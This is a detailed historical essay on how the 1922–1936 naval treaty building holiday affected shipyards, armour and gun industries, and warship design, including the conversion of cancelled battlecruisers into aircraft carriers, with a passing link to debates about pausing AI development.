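# What the Battleship Building Halt of 1922–1936 Did to Shipyards and Warship Design

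## What the naval treaties stopped and what building a battleship required

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit their navies, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. It stopped almost all construction of capital ships, then the term for battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried battleship guns but usually had less armour so that they could go faster. The ban, known as the building holiday, was to last ten years, with a few named exceptions. The 1930 London Naval Treaty extended it to the end of 1936.

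Before 1922, a small number of shipyards, steelworks and gun factories depended on orders for battleships. Most of them then had no new battleships to work on for over a decade, until the navies rearmed in the 1930s. The case has recently come up in the debate over pausing AI development, where people disagree about whether a pause would make an industry lose its skills or lead to a sudden burst of delayed progress when it ends. The naval case's relevance to either concern depends on what the treaties stopped and how much of a battleship came from industries with other customers.

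### The ships of 1921

The United States had the most capital ships under construction. Its 1916 programme provided for ten battleships and six battlecruisers, and The Spectator (1921) reported that the yards had finished one. On 12 November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap the other fifteen. Two of these were already afloat, some were more than 80 per cent complete, and the government had spent over $330 million on the fifteen, according to the speech and proposal printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

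Japan was pursuing an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Hughes listed the battleship *Mutsu* as launched, two more battleships and two battlecruisers as under construction, and another two battlecruisers for which the yards had gathered material. Eight more ships existed only as plans. Britain had four large ships on order, which the Americans called "new Hoods" after HMS *Hood*, the biggest warship in the Royal Navy. They would have totaled 172,000 tons, or 43,000 tons each.

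The treaty was slightly more lenient to the builders than Hughes's proposal. Japan kept *Mutsu*. To balance it, the United States could finish two battleships of the West Virginia class, and Britain could build two entirely new ships. The rest had to be given up, apart from a few hulls that the powers could complete as aircraft carriers. The American schedule, reproduced on ibiblio, lists thirteen unfinished ships for scrapping. The Japanese schedule, also on ibiblio, lists six unfinished ships and the eight planned ones, and the British schedule lists the four "building or projected". That makes 31 capital ships. The three navies also had to dispose of about fifty older ones.

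### What the clauses allowed

Article V of the treaty limited any new capital ship to 35,000 tons, and Article VI limited its guns to a calibre of 16 inches (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922). The tonnage limit applied to standard displacement, which is the weight of the ship fully equipped and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, already exceeded this limit, as did the four ships that Britain gave up.

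Each power also had a limit on the total tonnage of its capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had a separate limit of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy.

Within those ceilings a navy could build new ships to replace old ones. A capital ship could be replaced twenty years after its completion, and the keel of its successor could be laid three years before that. But no navy could lay a keel before 12 November 1931 unless the treaty named the ship as an exception. A table for each country listed what it could begin and what it had to scrap each year. Britain and the United States could each start two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933, two in 1934, one in 1935 and two in 1936. Japan could start one a year. The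 tables allowed three years from keel to completion and ended in 1942, with fifteen capital ships each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan.

France and Italy had better terms because the war had interrupted their building and their battleships were old. Each could lay down 35,000 tons in 1927, another 35,000 in 1929, and more from 1931 (the French figures are on ibiblio). Both countries reserved the right to divide this tonnage among ships as they pleased, provided no single ship exceeded 35,000 tons. The note to the Italian table, in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, states this reservation explicitly.

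Yards could still legally do a good deal of naval work during the holiday. The 1922 treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, though it held each ship other than a capital ship or carrier to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies could fit their old battleships with anti-torpedo bulges and thicker decks, adding up to 3,000 tons per ship. Under Articles XV and XVI, a yard could also build a battleship within the treaty's limits for a country outside the treaty, as long as the yard's own government notified the other powers. Hughes's draft would have forbidden anyone to make parts of hulls, engines or guns before a government had authorised the ship, but the signed treaty did not include this rule.

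The London Treaty of 1930 cancelled the restart of capital ship building. In Article 1, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers agreed not to use their rights to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 through 1936. For the three largest navies, this removed 26 ships from the Washington tables, or 910,000 tons if each ship was built to the maximum size. France and Italy kept the right to build the replacement tonnage due to them for 1927 and 1929.

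Article 2 of the London Treaty had the United States, Britain and Japan take another nine old capital ships out of service, though up to three could be kept as partly disarmed training ships. This cut the fleets at once to fifteen, fifteen and nine capital ships, the numbers the Washington tables had planned for 1942, but with almost none of the planned new ships. The powers kept their replacement rights despite the delay. The treaty also limited the three largest navies' cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which reduced the work that had partly made up for the lack of battleship orders.

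| Period | United States | British Empire | Japan | France and Italy, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–1930 | No new keels; two ships already building could be finished | Two new ships, from 1922 | No new keels | 35,000 tons from 1927 and 35,000 from 1929 |
| 1931–1936, as planned in 1922 | Ten ships | Ten ships | Six ships | A further 105,000 tons |
| 1931–1936, after the London Treaty | None | None | None | Only the 70,000 tons due from 1927 and 1929 |
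| From January 1937 | Holiday over | Holiday over | Holiday over | Holiday over |

The halt was therefore longest for the United States and Japan, which could start no capital ship between the 1922 treaty and the end of 1936. Britain could build two in the early 1920s and then no more. After 1927, the treaties never completely barred France and Italy from starting capital ships.

### How a battleship was made

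Several industries worked together to build a battleship, and the shipyard was only the most visible of them. *Britain at Work* (Cassell and Company, 1902), a popular survey, describes how the Royal Navy ordered battleships. It predates the turbine-driven battleship, but the division of labour it describes lasted.

In Britain, naval officers on the Board of Admiralty first decided a battleship's guns, armour thickness, speed and coal supply, and the Director of Naval Construction's department turned these decisions into drawings, as *Britain at Work* explains. The Admiralty then invited prices from selected firms it knew could do the job, or gave the work to one of its own dockyards. A contract usually allowed thirty or forty-two months. The record at the time was two years, set by the dockyards at Portsmouth and Chatham.

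Draughtsmen redrew the ship's lines at full size on the floor of a room called the mould loft, which exposed errors that were hard to see in small drawings. The yard took the exact curve of every frame and beam from these lines. Platers and riveters then built the hull on a slipway. All this was ordinary shipbuilding on a very large scale. The same slips, cranes and men could build passenger liners, but a yard that had built only simple cargo ships could not have done the work.

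The engines also had a civilian market. By 1921 large warships used steam turbines, in which jets of steam spin a bladed shaft, and some of the main advances had come from merchant shipping. Charles Parsons first tried geared turbines in 1910, in a merchant vessel. Gearing lets the turbine and the propeller each turn at its best speed. The Royal Navy later adopted the system in destroyers, then in cruisers and in *Hood*.

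To make armour, manufacturers cast very large ingots of alloy steel, pressed or rolled them into plates sometimes a foot or more thick, and then spent weeks heating and quenching each plate to give it a hard face that would break up a shell and a tough back that would keep it from cracking. They also had to bend and machine each plate to fit one place on a particular ship. Only navies wanted the product. In November 1926 the MP Charles Ammon told the Commons that Britain had five armour-plate plants and that one could supply every cruiser the country might build until 1931. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, did not dispute the figure in the exchange that Hansard (1926) records.

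Heavy guns took about as long to build as the ship. *Britain at Work* gives two years for the larger pieces, which is why the Admiralty ordered them when the builders laid the keel. A lantern-slide catalogue in the archive Lantern shows a steelworks casting the ingot for a gun tube, a 10,000-ton hydraulic press forging the jacket that fits around it, then the hardening plant and the machine shop where men turned the barrel. It also shows a forging press at work on a hollow shaft for a ship's propeller, so some of this equipment had civilian uses too. A steelmaker could keep a big press busy with shafts, but it had no peacetime customer for building up and rifling a 16-inch barrel.

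The gun mounting was perhaps the most specialised part. It consisted of the turret and everything that turned with it, including the hoists that brought shells and charges up from deep in the ship and the hydraulic or electric machinery that loaded, raised and aimed the guns. The makers assembled each mounting in a deep pit inside the factory to test it, then took it apart and rebuilt it in the ship. Cruisers needed turrets too, but much smaller ones. Fire control, the system for aiming the guns at long range, combined optical range-finders with calculating instruments that predicted where a moving target would be when the shells landed. Its makers drew on the ordinary optical and instrument trades, though only navies had a use for the finished equipment.

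Under the treaty's scrapping rules, a ship no longer counted as fit for war once its owners had removed the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the machinery for working the mountings and the fire-control instruments, along with ammunition, torpedoes, wireless and aircraft fittings. They also had to remove either the side armour and conning tower or the main engines. They could leave the hull until the later stage of breaking up.

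The halt's effect on knowledge is harder to trace than its effect on shipyard equipment. Designers could keep working on cruisers and carriers, and a plater could move to a liner, but much of what they knew was tacit, learned on the job and poorly preserved in drawings or manuals. *Fighting Ships that Require Knowledge and Experience* (2014), a study of American naval shipbuilding in the Second World War, attributes many of the warships to experienced firms whose design and production skills had taken years to develop.

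### Erosion and overhang

Capacity erosion is the loss of plant, firms, trained people or working knowledge while nobody is making the product. An overhang is unused potential that builds up when work on a technology stops but its inputs keep improving, so that progress after the halt is unusually fast. Claims about each need different evidence, though people sometimes group the two together as "the effects of a pause".

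The plainest evidence of erosion is lost equipment. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval armaments manufacture between 1918 and 1941, describes a British official's search for armaments capacity in 1937. He found that the former Beardmore shipyard at Dalmuir, on the Clyde, had lost its equipment before 1933 and needed complete re-tooling, while the backlog of orders for machine tools was prohibitive. Other evidence would be a fall in the tonnage of armour a country could make in a year, fewer firms able to bid, or first ships after the halt that took longer to build and had more faults than the last ones before it.

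Idle plant is weaker evidence of erosion. In July 1923 an Admiralty minister told the Commons that some of the plant able to make armour, gun mountings and ordnance for the current programme would stand idle, with no specific grant to maintain it (Hansard, 1923). Whether this led to erosion depends on what plant remained, and who still knew how to run it, when orders resumed.

Some losses during the holiday may also have had other causes. *Planning and Profits* links the decline of private British capability before 1931 to the Treasury's opposition to new ships, and after 1929 the slump closed yards that had never built a battleship. The case for blaming the treaties would be stronger if the damage were concentrated in armour and heavy gun mountings, which had few other buyers, and if merchant yards in the same towns fared better.

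An overhang is harder to establish. A battleship begun in 1937 would probably have been better than one begun in 1921 even without a halt, because engineers had had sixteen more years, so improvement alone is little evidence of an overhang. There must also have been a jump, meaning that gains came faster after the halt than before it, or that the first new ships were better than steady building would have produced by the same date. The jump must have come from a stock of advances in turbines, steel, aircraft or cruisers that battleship builders had been unable to use. Any estimate of what steady building would have produced involves guesswork, because it did not happen. Size is a particularly bad measure of progress, because a 35,000-ton ship of the 1930s was smaller than the ships Britain gave up in 1922. Fairer measures are the speed, protection or range designers got out of each ton, and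 the rate at which the yards could turn ships out.

Both claims can be true for different parts of the same ship. Turbine makers kept their merchant and cruiser customers during the halt and could go on improving their engines, while the shops that made battleship turrets had only much smaller work. A navy that resumed building battleships could therefore get better machinery than it had in 1921 but still have to wait for gun mountings, and the ship could not go to sea without them.

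## The choice between a full stop and slow replacement, and the cancellations of 1922

At Washington, Hughes asked the three largest navies to scrap the capital ships they were building and to start no others for ten years. The British Admiralty also wanted limits. Ernle Chatfield, the Assistant Chief of the Naval Staff, had drawn up proposals that autumn to fix the number of capital ships and replace each one after twenty years. But Admiralty officers opposed a complete stop, and for five weeks they argued for replacing the fleet slowly and continuously. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) follows the dispute through the British papers.

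David Beatty, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the Royal Navy, accepted the scrapping and did not contest the 35,000-ton limit, but he objected to a ten-year building holiday because of its effect on industry. He said that Britain had already had a five-year holiday, which had almost broken the armament firms. Another ten years, he argued, would require a large government subsidy, defeating the aim of saving money, and would end in a rush of building that cost far more than a small, steady programme.

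### The industrial argument

The Admiralty's case started from the fact that armour works and gun-mounting shops had only one kind of customer. *Planning and Profits* points out that large parts of a naval firm could stand idle even when merchant orders were plentiful. Beatty warned in 1920, during a merchant shipbuilding boom, that men experienced in warship work were dispersing. Eustace Tennyson D'Eyncourt, the Director of Naval Construction, predicted a serious shortage of trained staff and mechanics if naval building stopped altogether.

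Owners would therefore not keep specialist plant for orders ten years away unless the state paid them to. According to Gamble, the Admiralty estimated on 30 November 1921 that the capital cost of armour plant was about £30 million and that subsidies for slipways, armour and gun mountings would cost £5–6 million a year. Over ten years, the subsidies would have cost £50–60 million, more than the £37.5 million the navy had expected to spend on its next four battlecruisers. The Admiralty had an interest in making the building holiday look expensive, so its estimates may be too high.

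The claim that skills would lapse was plausible but untested. For more than thirty years, private yards had received naval orders often enough to keep their men and renew their machinery, so nobody had seen what a ten-year gap would do. Beatty's "holiday of 5 years" was an exaggeration, since the Clyde shipbuilder John Brown had recently finished *Hood*.

The last part of the argument concerned the fleet's age. Most of the larger British ships had entered service between 1915 and 1917. If each served for twenty years, they would all need replacing in the mid-1930s, and builders would have to lay the new keels about three years earlier. Steady building could spread the work by replacing some ships early, but a complete stop until late 1931 ruled that out.

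Beatty's staff expected six or seven years of frantic work after the holiday, with up to six ships under construction at once. They preferred to keep two docks constantly occupied. The amount of work is nearly the same, since six docks used for seven years come to 42 dock-years and two docks used for twenty years come to 40. But the rush needs three times as many docks, with armour and gun plant to match, and leaves them empty for thirteen years in every twenty. The staff added that a country with two docks in use would be less able to start an arms race than a country with six.

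The Admiralty then consulted the main naval manufacturers and recommended building two ships every three years. Beatty told the British delegation that Hughes's schedule would require Britain to lay down fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, more than its yards could build at once even in 1921. A month later, in his own figures, he put the number at ten, which was still a steep peak. The table compares those figures, which Gamble reproduces, with the schedule in the signed treaty.

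| British capital ships to be started | Hughes's plan, as Beatty calculated it | Beatty's alternative | Signed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1925–1929 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1931 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1932 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1933 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1934 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1935 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1936 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Beatty estimated that the full holiday would cost about £20 million more than gradual replacement, plus another £20 million in unemployment relief. But his alternative required money in the 1920s, when the Treasury was cutting spending hardest, and it would have retired two ships in 1928 that Hughes's schedule kept into the 1930s.

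### The replies from Washington and London

The American government considered a complete ten-year stop essential to its plan, according to *Armaments*, a newspaper report cabled from Washington on 18 November 1921. Hughes had based the plan on the ships each navy already had, because he thought arguments over what each country needed would never end. But at a meeting of naval experts on 16 November, the American side recognised that other countries might find it hard to maintain their armament plants. Within hours of Hughes's speech, the Secretary of the Navy had privately told Lord Lee, the First Lord of the Admiralty, that he saw similar weaknesses in the ten-year stop.

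Prime Minister David Lloyd George gave the fullest reply to Beatty in a telegram of 15 November. He accepted that shipbuilding plant would have to expand suddenly when the holiday ended, but thought the holiday justified this. He said he would rather subsidise the necessary plant than spoil the effect on world peace by building battleships. A freeze would also protect Britain's existing battleships. Almost all of them predated the lessons of Jutland, the 1916 battle between the British and German fleets, and new foreign ships would have made them obsolete.

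Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, took Beatty's side at first. He replied that subsidies would be expensive and that later governments might not keep paying them. He also said that other countries might take over their own naval plant and so be better able to build warships than Britain. He was right to doubt the subsidies, because in 1923 there was still no specific grant for idle plant.

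The Admiralty also feared that submarines and aircraft would improve during a holiday while capital ships did not. Lloyd George expected submarines and aircraft to overtake the battleship anyway. In early December he told Balfour that in ten years it might be impossible to build a capital ship that could withstand attack, especially within the treaty's size limit. Britain could also replace its ships more slowly than the plan allowed, and so keep less building capacity.

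This mattered for Beatty's sums because he had assumed that Britain would eventually replace its whole battle fleet. If it did not, there would be no rush of orders, and money spent on keeping the yards ready would be wasted. Some MPs had similar doubts during the Commons debate of 16 March 1922 on the navy estimates, the annual request for naval funds. Hansard (1922) records Lieutenant-Colonel Burgoyne wondering whether any country would dare ask its people for £10 million a ship after ten years without building any. Commander Bellairs expected the powers to make a fresh agreement before the question arose, as they did in 1930.

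The Cabinet settled the matter within the British government. On 10 December Lord Curzon, the Foreign Secretary, instructed the delegation to accept the ten-year holiday and accused the admirals on both sides of trying to frustrate it. Beatty denied the accusation. Balfour defended the talks with the Americans but stopped opposing the holiday. Gamble finds no sign that the Cabinet took notice of Beatty's last paper, written a week later.

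### How Britain got two new battleships

Britain's two new ships came out of a dispute between the United States and Japan. Hughes's plan would have scrapped *Mutsu*. The Japanese said she was complete and practically in commission, and the savings of Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for her. When Hughes gave way, he wanted the United States to finish two of its own ships in compensation. The Americans chose *Colorado* and *Washington*, then replaced *Washington* with *West Virginia*, on which they had spent more, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website.

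Britain had no equivalent ships to finish, so Balfour asked to build two of the very large ships it had planned, which the Admiralty wanted at 45,000 tons or more. Hughes insisted on 35,000 tons but agreed to leave fuel and water out of the measurement, which allowed each ship about 2,000 tons more. Britain agreed to scrap four older battleships once the new pair, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, were complete. British ministers also wanted the ships because they expected the work to reduce unemployment on the Clyde and the Tyne.

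The negotiators also spread out the restart. Under the signed treaty, Britain could begin only one or two capital ships in any year from 1931, compared with the four that Beatty had expected in 1932. This answered much of the objection about bunching but left the gap in the 1920s. Burgoyne seems to have missed the change, since he told the Commons that Britain would have to begin seven ships in 1931 and the United States nine. The 1930 treaty undid much of the benefit by postponing these ships while the old fleets aged.

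### The cancellations

British builders immediately lost contracts for four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each, held by John Brown, Fairfield, Beardmore and Swan Hunter. *Planning and Profits* states that outstanding orders in British yards fell 94 per cent, from nearly £12 million before the negotiations to £721,000 six months after the treaty was signed.

Those numbers appear to measure only the fall in one year's planned spending on new capital ships. In the March 1922 debate, less than six weeks after the signing, the Admiralty's parliamentary secretary gave the planned spending for the financial year 1922–23 as £11,810,000 on the four battlecruisers and £721,000 on *Nelson* and *Rodney*, a fall of 94 per cent. The figure for *Nelson* and *Rodney* was especially low because the two ships needed fresh designs and would not be started until early 1923.

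The loss can also be measured over the life of the contracts. The Admiralty had expected to spend £37.5 million on the four battlecruisers, and Burgoyne guessed that the two replacements would cost £7–10 million each. On those figures, the builders lost roughly half the value of the work, or somewhat more. The drop from the previous year was much smaller. Parliament had provided about £2 million that year to start the battlecruisers, and the new figure was only about £1.25 million lower. Most of the "lost" £11 million was therefore work that firms were expecting but had not yet begun. The parliamentary secretary said that the Treasury would get back any of the £2 million not spent on work already done.

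Armstrong-Whitworth, on the Tyne, and Cammell Laird, at Birkenhead on the Mersey, laid down the replacement ships. Neither firm had lost a battlecruiser in the cancellations. The Clyde, which had lost three hulls, received no replacements, despite the ministers' hopes.

The treaty cancelled all four battlecruisers, but the Treasury might have delayed or reduced the order anyway. Navy General Board goes further and describes the orders as bargaining counters that the Treasury never intended to fund. Gamble gives good reasons to doubt this. The Cabinet authorised the ships in July 1921 to match American and Japanese building, months before the conference, and the estimates included substantial funding for them. The bluff was a second group of four battleships, which Winston Churchill suggested announcing as a paper programme. Still, the Chancellor had warned about the cost of the battlecruisers,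 and by October a government committee on spending cuts under Sir Eric Geddes was asking what would happen if the navy started only two.

American builders had to give up thirteen partly built capital ships, and Japanese builders six. By Burgoyne's figures, the Americans had already spent about £80 million on the fifteen ships in Hughes's offer, more than twice the expected cost of all four British battlecruisers.

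Some of these ships might have been cancelled even without a treaty. The American government had only part of the money for its programme. Japan's battle fleet took about a third of the national budget in 1921, which helped persuade the country's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, to accept limits. Counting every cancelled ship therefore probably overstates how much work the treaty took away.

The first large dismissals announced in Britain were in the royal dockyards, which employed nearly 60,000 men. The Admiralty planned to cut more than 10,000 of them, with the heaviest reductions at Rosyth in Scotland. These cuts were due more to government economies than to the treaty. The parliamentary secretary told the Commons that about £800,000 of the dockyard savings could have been made before the conference, and he attributed only another £350,000 to the agreement. The dockyards still had more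 men than before the war, but the cuts meant delaying or abandoning useful work. According to Hansard, the estimates included a provisional £3 million for sailors leaving the service and for dockyard gratuities and pensions.

The private yards lost their naval orders during a slump in merchant shipbuilding. Almost a third of British shipyard workers were unemployed by the end of 1923, compared with very few in 1920. Many of them had worked in yards that had never built a battleship, so the treaty cannot explain most of the increase.

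### Why the firms were unprepared

The firms had expected fewer orders after the war. Naval work had always risen and fallen, and in 1919 the government had told the services to plan for no major war for ten years. But in 1920 ministers had promised Parliament that the navy would not be inferior to any other. The firms took this to mean that Britain would at least keep replacing its ships, and the battlecruiser contracts seemed to confirm it.

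*Planning and Profits* also blames poor communication. The Admiralty had been arguing with the Treasury over new ships since 1920 and knew that cancellation was possible, but did little to warn the industry. This was odd, because staff often moved between the Admiralty and the industry. D'Eyncourt himself had worked for Fairfield and Armstrong's. The history finds little sign that company boards seriously considered an almost complete loss of orders until the treaty was nearly signed.

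The Admiralty consulted manufacturers in mid-November 1921, which suggests that the firms knew of the danger somewhat earlier, and Hughes had in any case announced his plan in public. Few people could have warned them before his speech, since only eleven had known about the plan, according to Gamble. The parliamentary secretary later admitted that the government had not imagined the conference could affect even its first four new ships. The firms had less than three months between the speech and the signing of the treaty, and for part of that time the Admiralty, their main customer, was still trying to persuade the Cabinet against a complete stop.

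## Capital ship hulls converted into aircraft carriers

Article IX of the Washington Treaty limited aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, but let each power build two of up to 33,000 tons if they fitted within its total carrier tonnage. To save money, it could convert two capital ships, finished or unfinished, that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Article XIII prohibited converting any other ship marked for scrapping into a warship.

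Other clauses prevented navies from building battleships with flight decks by limiting a carrier's guns to a caliber of 8 inches. A carrier of more than 27,000 tons could have only eight guns of that size. Carriers already built or under construction in November 1921 counted as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age. Ships of 10,000 tons or less did not count as carriers.

| Carrier | Original ship and its state | Keel laid | Place of conversion | Finished as a carrier | Aircraft at first |
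|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* | Battlecruiser, about one-third complete | 1921 | Fore River, Quincy, Massachusetts | December 1927 | 78 |
| *Saratoga* | Battlecruiser, about one-third complete | 1920 | New York Shipbuilding, Camden, New Jersey | November 1927 | 78 |
| *Akagi* | Battlecruiser, about 40 per cent complete | 1920 | Kure naval arsenal | March 1927 | 60 |
| *Kaga* | Battleship, launched in 1921 by Kawasaki at Kobe | 1920 | Yokosuka naval arsenal | March 1928 | 60 |
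| *Béarn* | Battleship, launched unfinished in 1920 | 1914 | Forges et Chantiers de la Méditerranée, La Seyne | May 1927 | 32–40 |
| *Courageous* | Finished warship | 1915 | Devonport dockyard | 1928 | 48 |
| *Glorious* | Finished warship | 1915 | Rosyth and Devonport dockyards | 1930 | 48 |

Only the American ships used the 33,000-ton allowance. Japan declared its two conversions at 26,900 tons each, just inside the ordinary limit. It had planned to convert *Akagi* and her sister ship *Amagi*, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked *Amagi* on the slipway. Japan converted *Kaga*, a battleship hull due to be scrapped, instead.

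France could convert *Béarn* into a carrier without relying on Article IX. The treaty required only the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of their unfinished capital ships, and *Béarn* was small enough to count as an ordinary carrier.

Britain had no unfinished hulls to convert, because it had not yet laid down its four battlecruisers. It instead converted *Courageous* and *Glorious*, two fast, thinly armoured ships that had entered service during the war with four 15-inch guns each. Neither was on the treaty's list of capital ships Britain could keep. Their half-sister *Furious* had already become a carrier during the war, and the navy rebuilt her again by 1925.

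### How a battlecruiser became a carrier

The American navy ordered *Lexington* and *Saratoga* in 1917, but it gave priority to other ships during the war and redesigned the pair in 1919. Work on them stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed, according to the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs' *Increase in Limit of Cost of Naval Vessels* (1927).

The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on what ships the navy needed, set out the requirements for the conversion on 17 February. Shipscribe's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* dates the first plan to the next day. The designers worked this fast because they had been drawing large carriers for more than a year. Admirals and aviators discussed the plans before the House Committee on Naval Affairs on 20 and 21 February (*Statement of Hon. Theodore Roosevelt, Assistant Secretary of the Navy*, 1922). Congress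 authorised the work on 1 July, and the navy changed the two building contracts on 30 October and 2 November, nearly nine months after work stopped.

The builders kept the hulls and engines. Each ship had sixteen boilers, whose steam drove turbines connected to electric generators. The generators powered two motors on each of the four propeller shafts. Each motor produced 22,500 horsepower and was about five times the size of any earlier electric motor. The plant was designed for 180,000 horsepower and a speed of just over 33 knots, and both ships exceeded this in their trials.

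The yard had little to remove when it converted *Saratoga*. Photographs from 8 March 1922, reproduced in the USS Saratoga Association's *Saratoga IV*, show parts of her barbettes, the armoured cylinders that support heavy turrets, resting on blocks on the deck, not yet fixed in place. The finished carrier had eight 8-inch guns in four small turrets instead of the eight 16-inch guns planned for the battlecruiser.

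The designers had to work out almost everything to do with aircraft from scratch. Ernest Perham, a draughtsman on the project, reported in October 1922 that his office had drawn eighteen arrangements of aircraft in the hangar, all still in pencil. The early ones allowed for aircraft with a 70-foot wingspan, while later ones used a 50-foot bomber with folding wings. For the lifts between hangar and flight deck, the designers considered wire ropes and large screws before choosing hydraulic plungers recommended by the Otis Elevator Company. They expected both lifts together to make a round trip every four minutes.

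The designers had wanted a completely clear flight deck, but wind-tunnel tests in 1921 showed that even a slight crosswind would draw boiler smoke across it. They therefore put a tall funnel and the bridge on the starboard side, in a structure called an island.

Guns caused more disagreement. In January 1922 the Bureau of Aeronautics, which ran the navy's aviation, argued that a carrier's own aircraft made anti-aircraft guns unnecessary. The General Board replied that the aircraft might be away when an attack came and would be useless at night. It added that guns would be easy to remove later but expensive to add.

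The designers had very little American experience with carriers. The navy's first, *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that entered service in March 1922. An aircraft first landed on her deck on 26 October, four days before the navy changed *Saratoga*'s contract. The Bureau of Aeronautics asked for catapults partly because nobody knew whether aircraft could take off quickly enough without them.

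The ships also turned out too heavy for the treaty. At about 36,000 tons each, they could have met the 33,000-ton limit only with much weaker engines. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the American navy avoided this by applying the 3,000-ton allowance for better protecting existing ships to these two, which were still being built, and continued to list them at 33,000 tons.

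Converting a hull saved less money than the treaty's wording might suggest. Early estimates put a new carrier at $27.1 million and a conversion at $22.4 million, in addition to the $6.7 million already spent on each hull. A ship designed as a carrier would have been half a knot faster and had more hangar space, but the converted hulls were better protected against torpedoes.

### How much work the conversions supplied

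*Saratoga* ultimately cost about $44 million and *Lexington* about $46 million. Congress had set a limit of $23 million per ship in 1922, raised it to $34 million in 1925, and was considering $40 million by 1927. President Coolidge called the two carriers "a very heavy expense" in the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 24, 1926* (1926).

These costs are a poor measure of the work involved. Wages and material prices had risen, and some new aircraft equipment had cost more than expected, but in its 1927 report the committee attributed the latest increase mainly to a lack of other orders. For long periods, each carrier was the only important job in a yard equipped for much more work, so it carried most of the yard's overheads. The builders had little reason to economise, since they were paid their costs plus a fixed fee of $2 million per ship.

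Weight gives a better estimate of how much work each conversion replaced. The battlecruiser design displaced 43,500 tons and the conversion plan 38,830. If a third of the battlecruiser's weight was already in place and all of it stayed, finishing her as designed would have added 29,000 tons, and finishing her as a carrier added about 24,300, or 84 per cent as much. The shipyard probably lost less work than that suggests, because much of the difference was guns, turrets and armour made in other factories. Each conversion therefore replaced most of the work the yard had lost on that ship.

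Few yards benefited from the conversions, which saved two of the thirteen unfinished ships that the United States gave up. Four sister ships at Newport News and Philadelphia were scrapped where they stood. Japan saved two of its six unfinished ships.

Britain's two conversions cost about £2 million each, roughly a ninth of what the Admiralty had expected to spend on its four battlecruisers. The royal dockyards did the work, so it did not help the private firms that had lost the battlecruiser orders.

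The conversions did even less for the specialist trades. Engine makers could build machinery as powerful as the battlecruisers would have had, but a carrier needed no 16-inch guns, mountings or thick turret armour. Converting *Courageous* and *Glorious* left Britain with four spare 15-inch turrets, which the navy stored and later used in the battleship *Vanguard*.

### Whether the treaty created the large carrier

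The idea of converting other ships into aircraft carriers was older than the treaty, which is sometimes credited with creating the large carrier by giving navies spare battlecruiser hulls. Britain had already made *Argus* from an unfinished liner and was turning a battleship ordered by Chile into *Eagle*.

The American navy had also wanted large, fast carriers for some time. According to a post on the Secret Projects forum, *USN post WW1 700ft aircraft carrier*, the General Board recommended six in September 1918, each able to reach 35 knots and carry 45 aircraft. A forum post is weak evidence, but other records also suggest American interest in carriers. In April 1919 Rear Admiral Josiah McKean (1919) reported that the Board wanted substitute carriers as soon as possible, before Congress authorised a proper one. That year the army airman Billy Mitchell asked for two carriers with 900-foot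 flight decks, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

The navy's own drawings are the best evidence that the treaty made its planned carrier smaller. Shipscribe's *Aircraft Carrier Preliminary Design Drawings* lists five designs for new carriers from November 1920 to September 1921. They range from 25,500 to 39,000 tons, with speeds of 29.5 to nearly 35 knots. The largest were bigger than the treaty would allow. The designers reused much of this work in the conversions.

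Congress was the main obstacle to building large carriers. In 1919 it had paid only for the conversion of *Langley*, which could make about 14 knots. The 39,000-ton carrier was still only a design when the navy shelved it in November 1921. The treaty made it much easier to ask Congress for two big carriers, because the government had already paid for part of each hull and would otherwise have had to scrap both.

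Congress was much less willing to pay for new carriers afterwards. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had used 66,000 tons of the American allowance of 135,000, officially leaving 69,000. In 1927 the General Board proposed using this for five 13,800-ton carriers, to be built one a year. Congress approved one in *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929), with a cost limit of $19 million.

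The president suspended work on USS *Ranger* until the London conference was over. In September 1930 the lowest bid to build her was about $2.2 million more than the money available. The navy saved money by giving up her catapults, simplifying her fire control and reducing her arresting gear, which stopped aircraft as they landed. She entered service in 1934, twelve years after the Washington treaty was signed.

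The United States built more carriers only when the politics of public spending changed. A U.S. Senate document records that senators voted 44 to 21 for a bill that included four new carriers, but the House took no action. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration used public-works money to build *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, of about 20,000 tons each. Congress authorised another carrier, *Wasp*, in 1934, but it had to be small because only about 15,000 tons of the allowance remained.

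### What the fleet exercises taught

*Langley* had already shown that carriers were useful. Her scouting flights in an exercise off California in March 1925 impressed official observers, who asked the navy to finish *Lexington* and *Saratoga* sooner. Her captain, Joseph Reeves, kept more aircraft on deck and launched and landed them faster than some experienced aviators thought safe. His methods became the basis of American carrier operations, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*.

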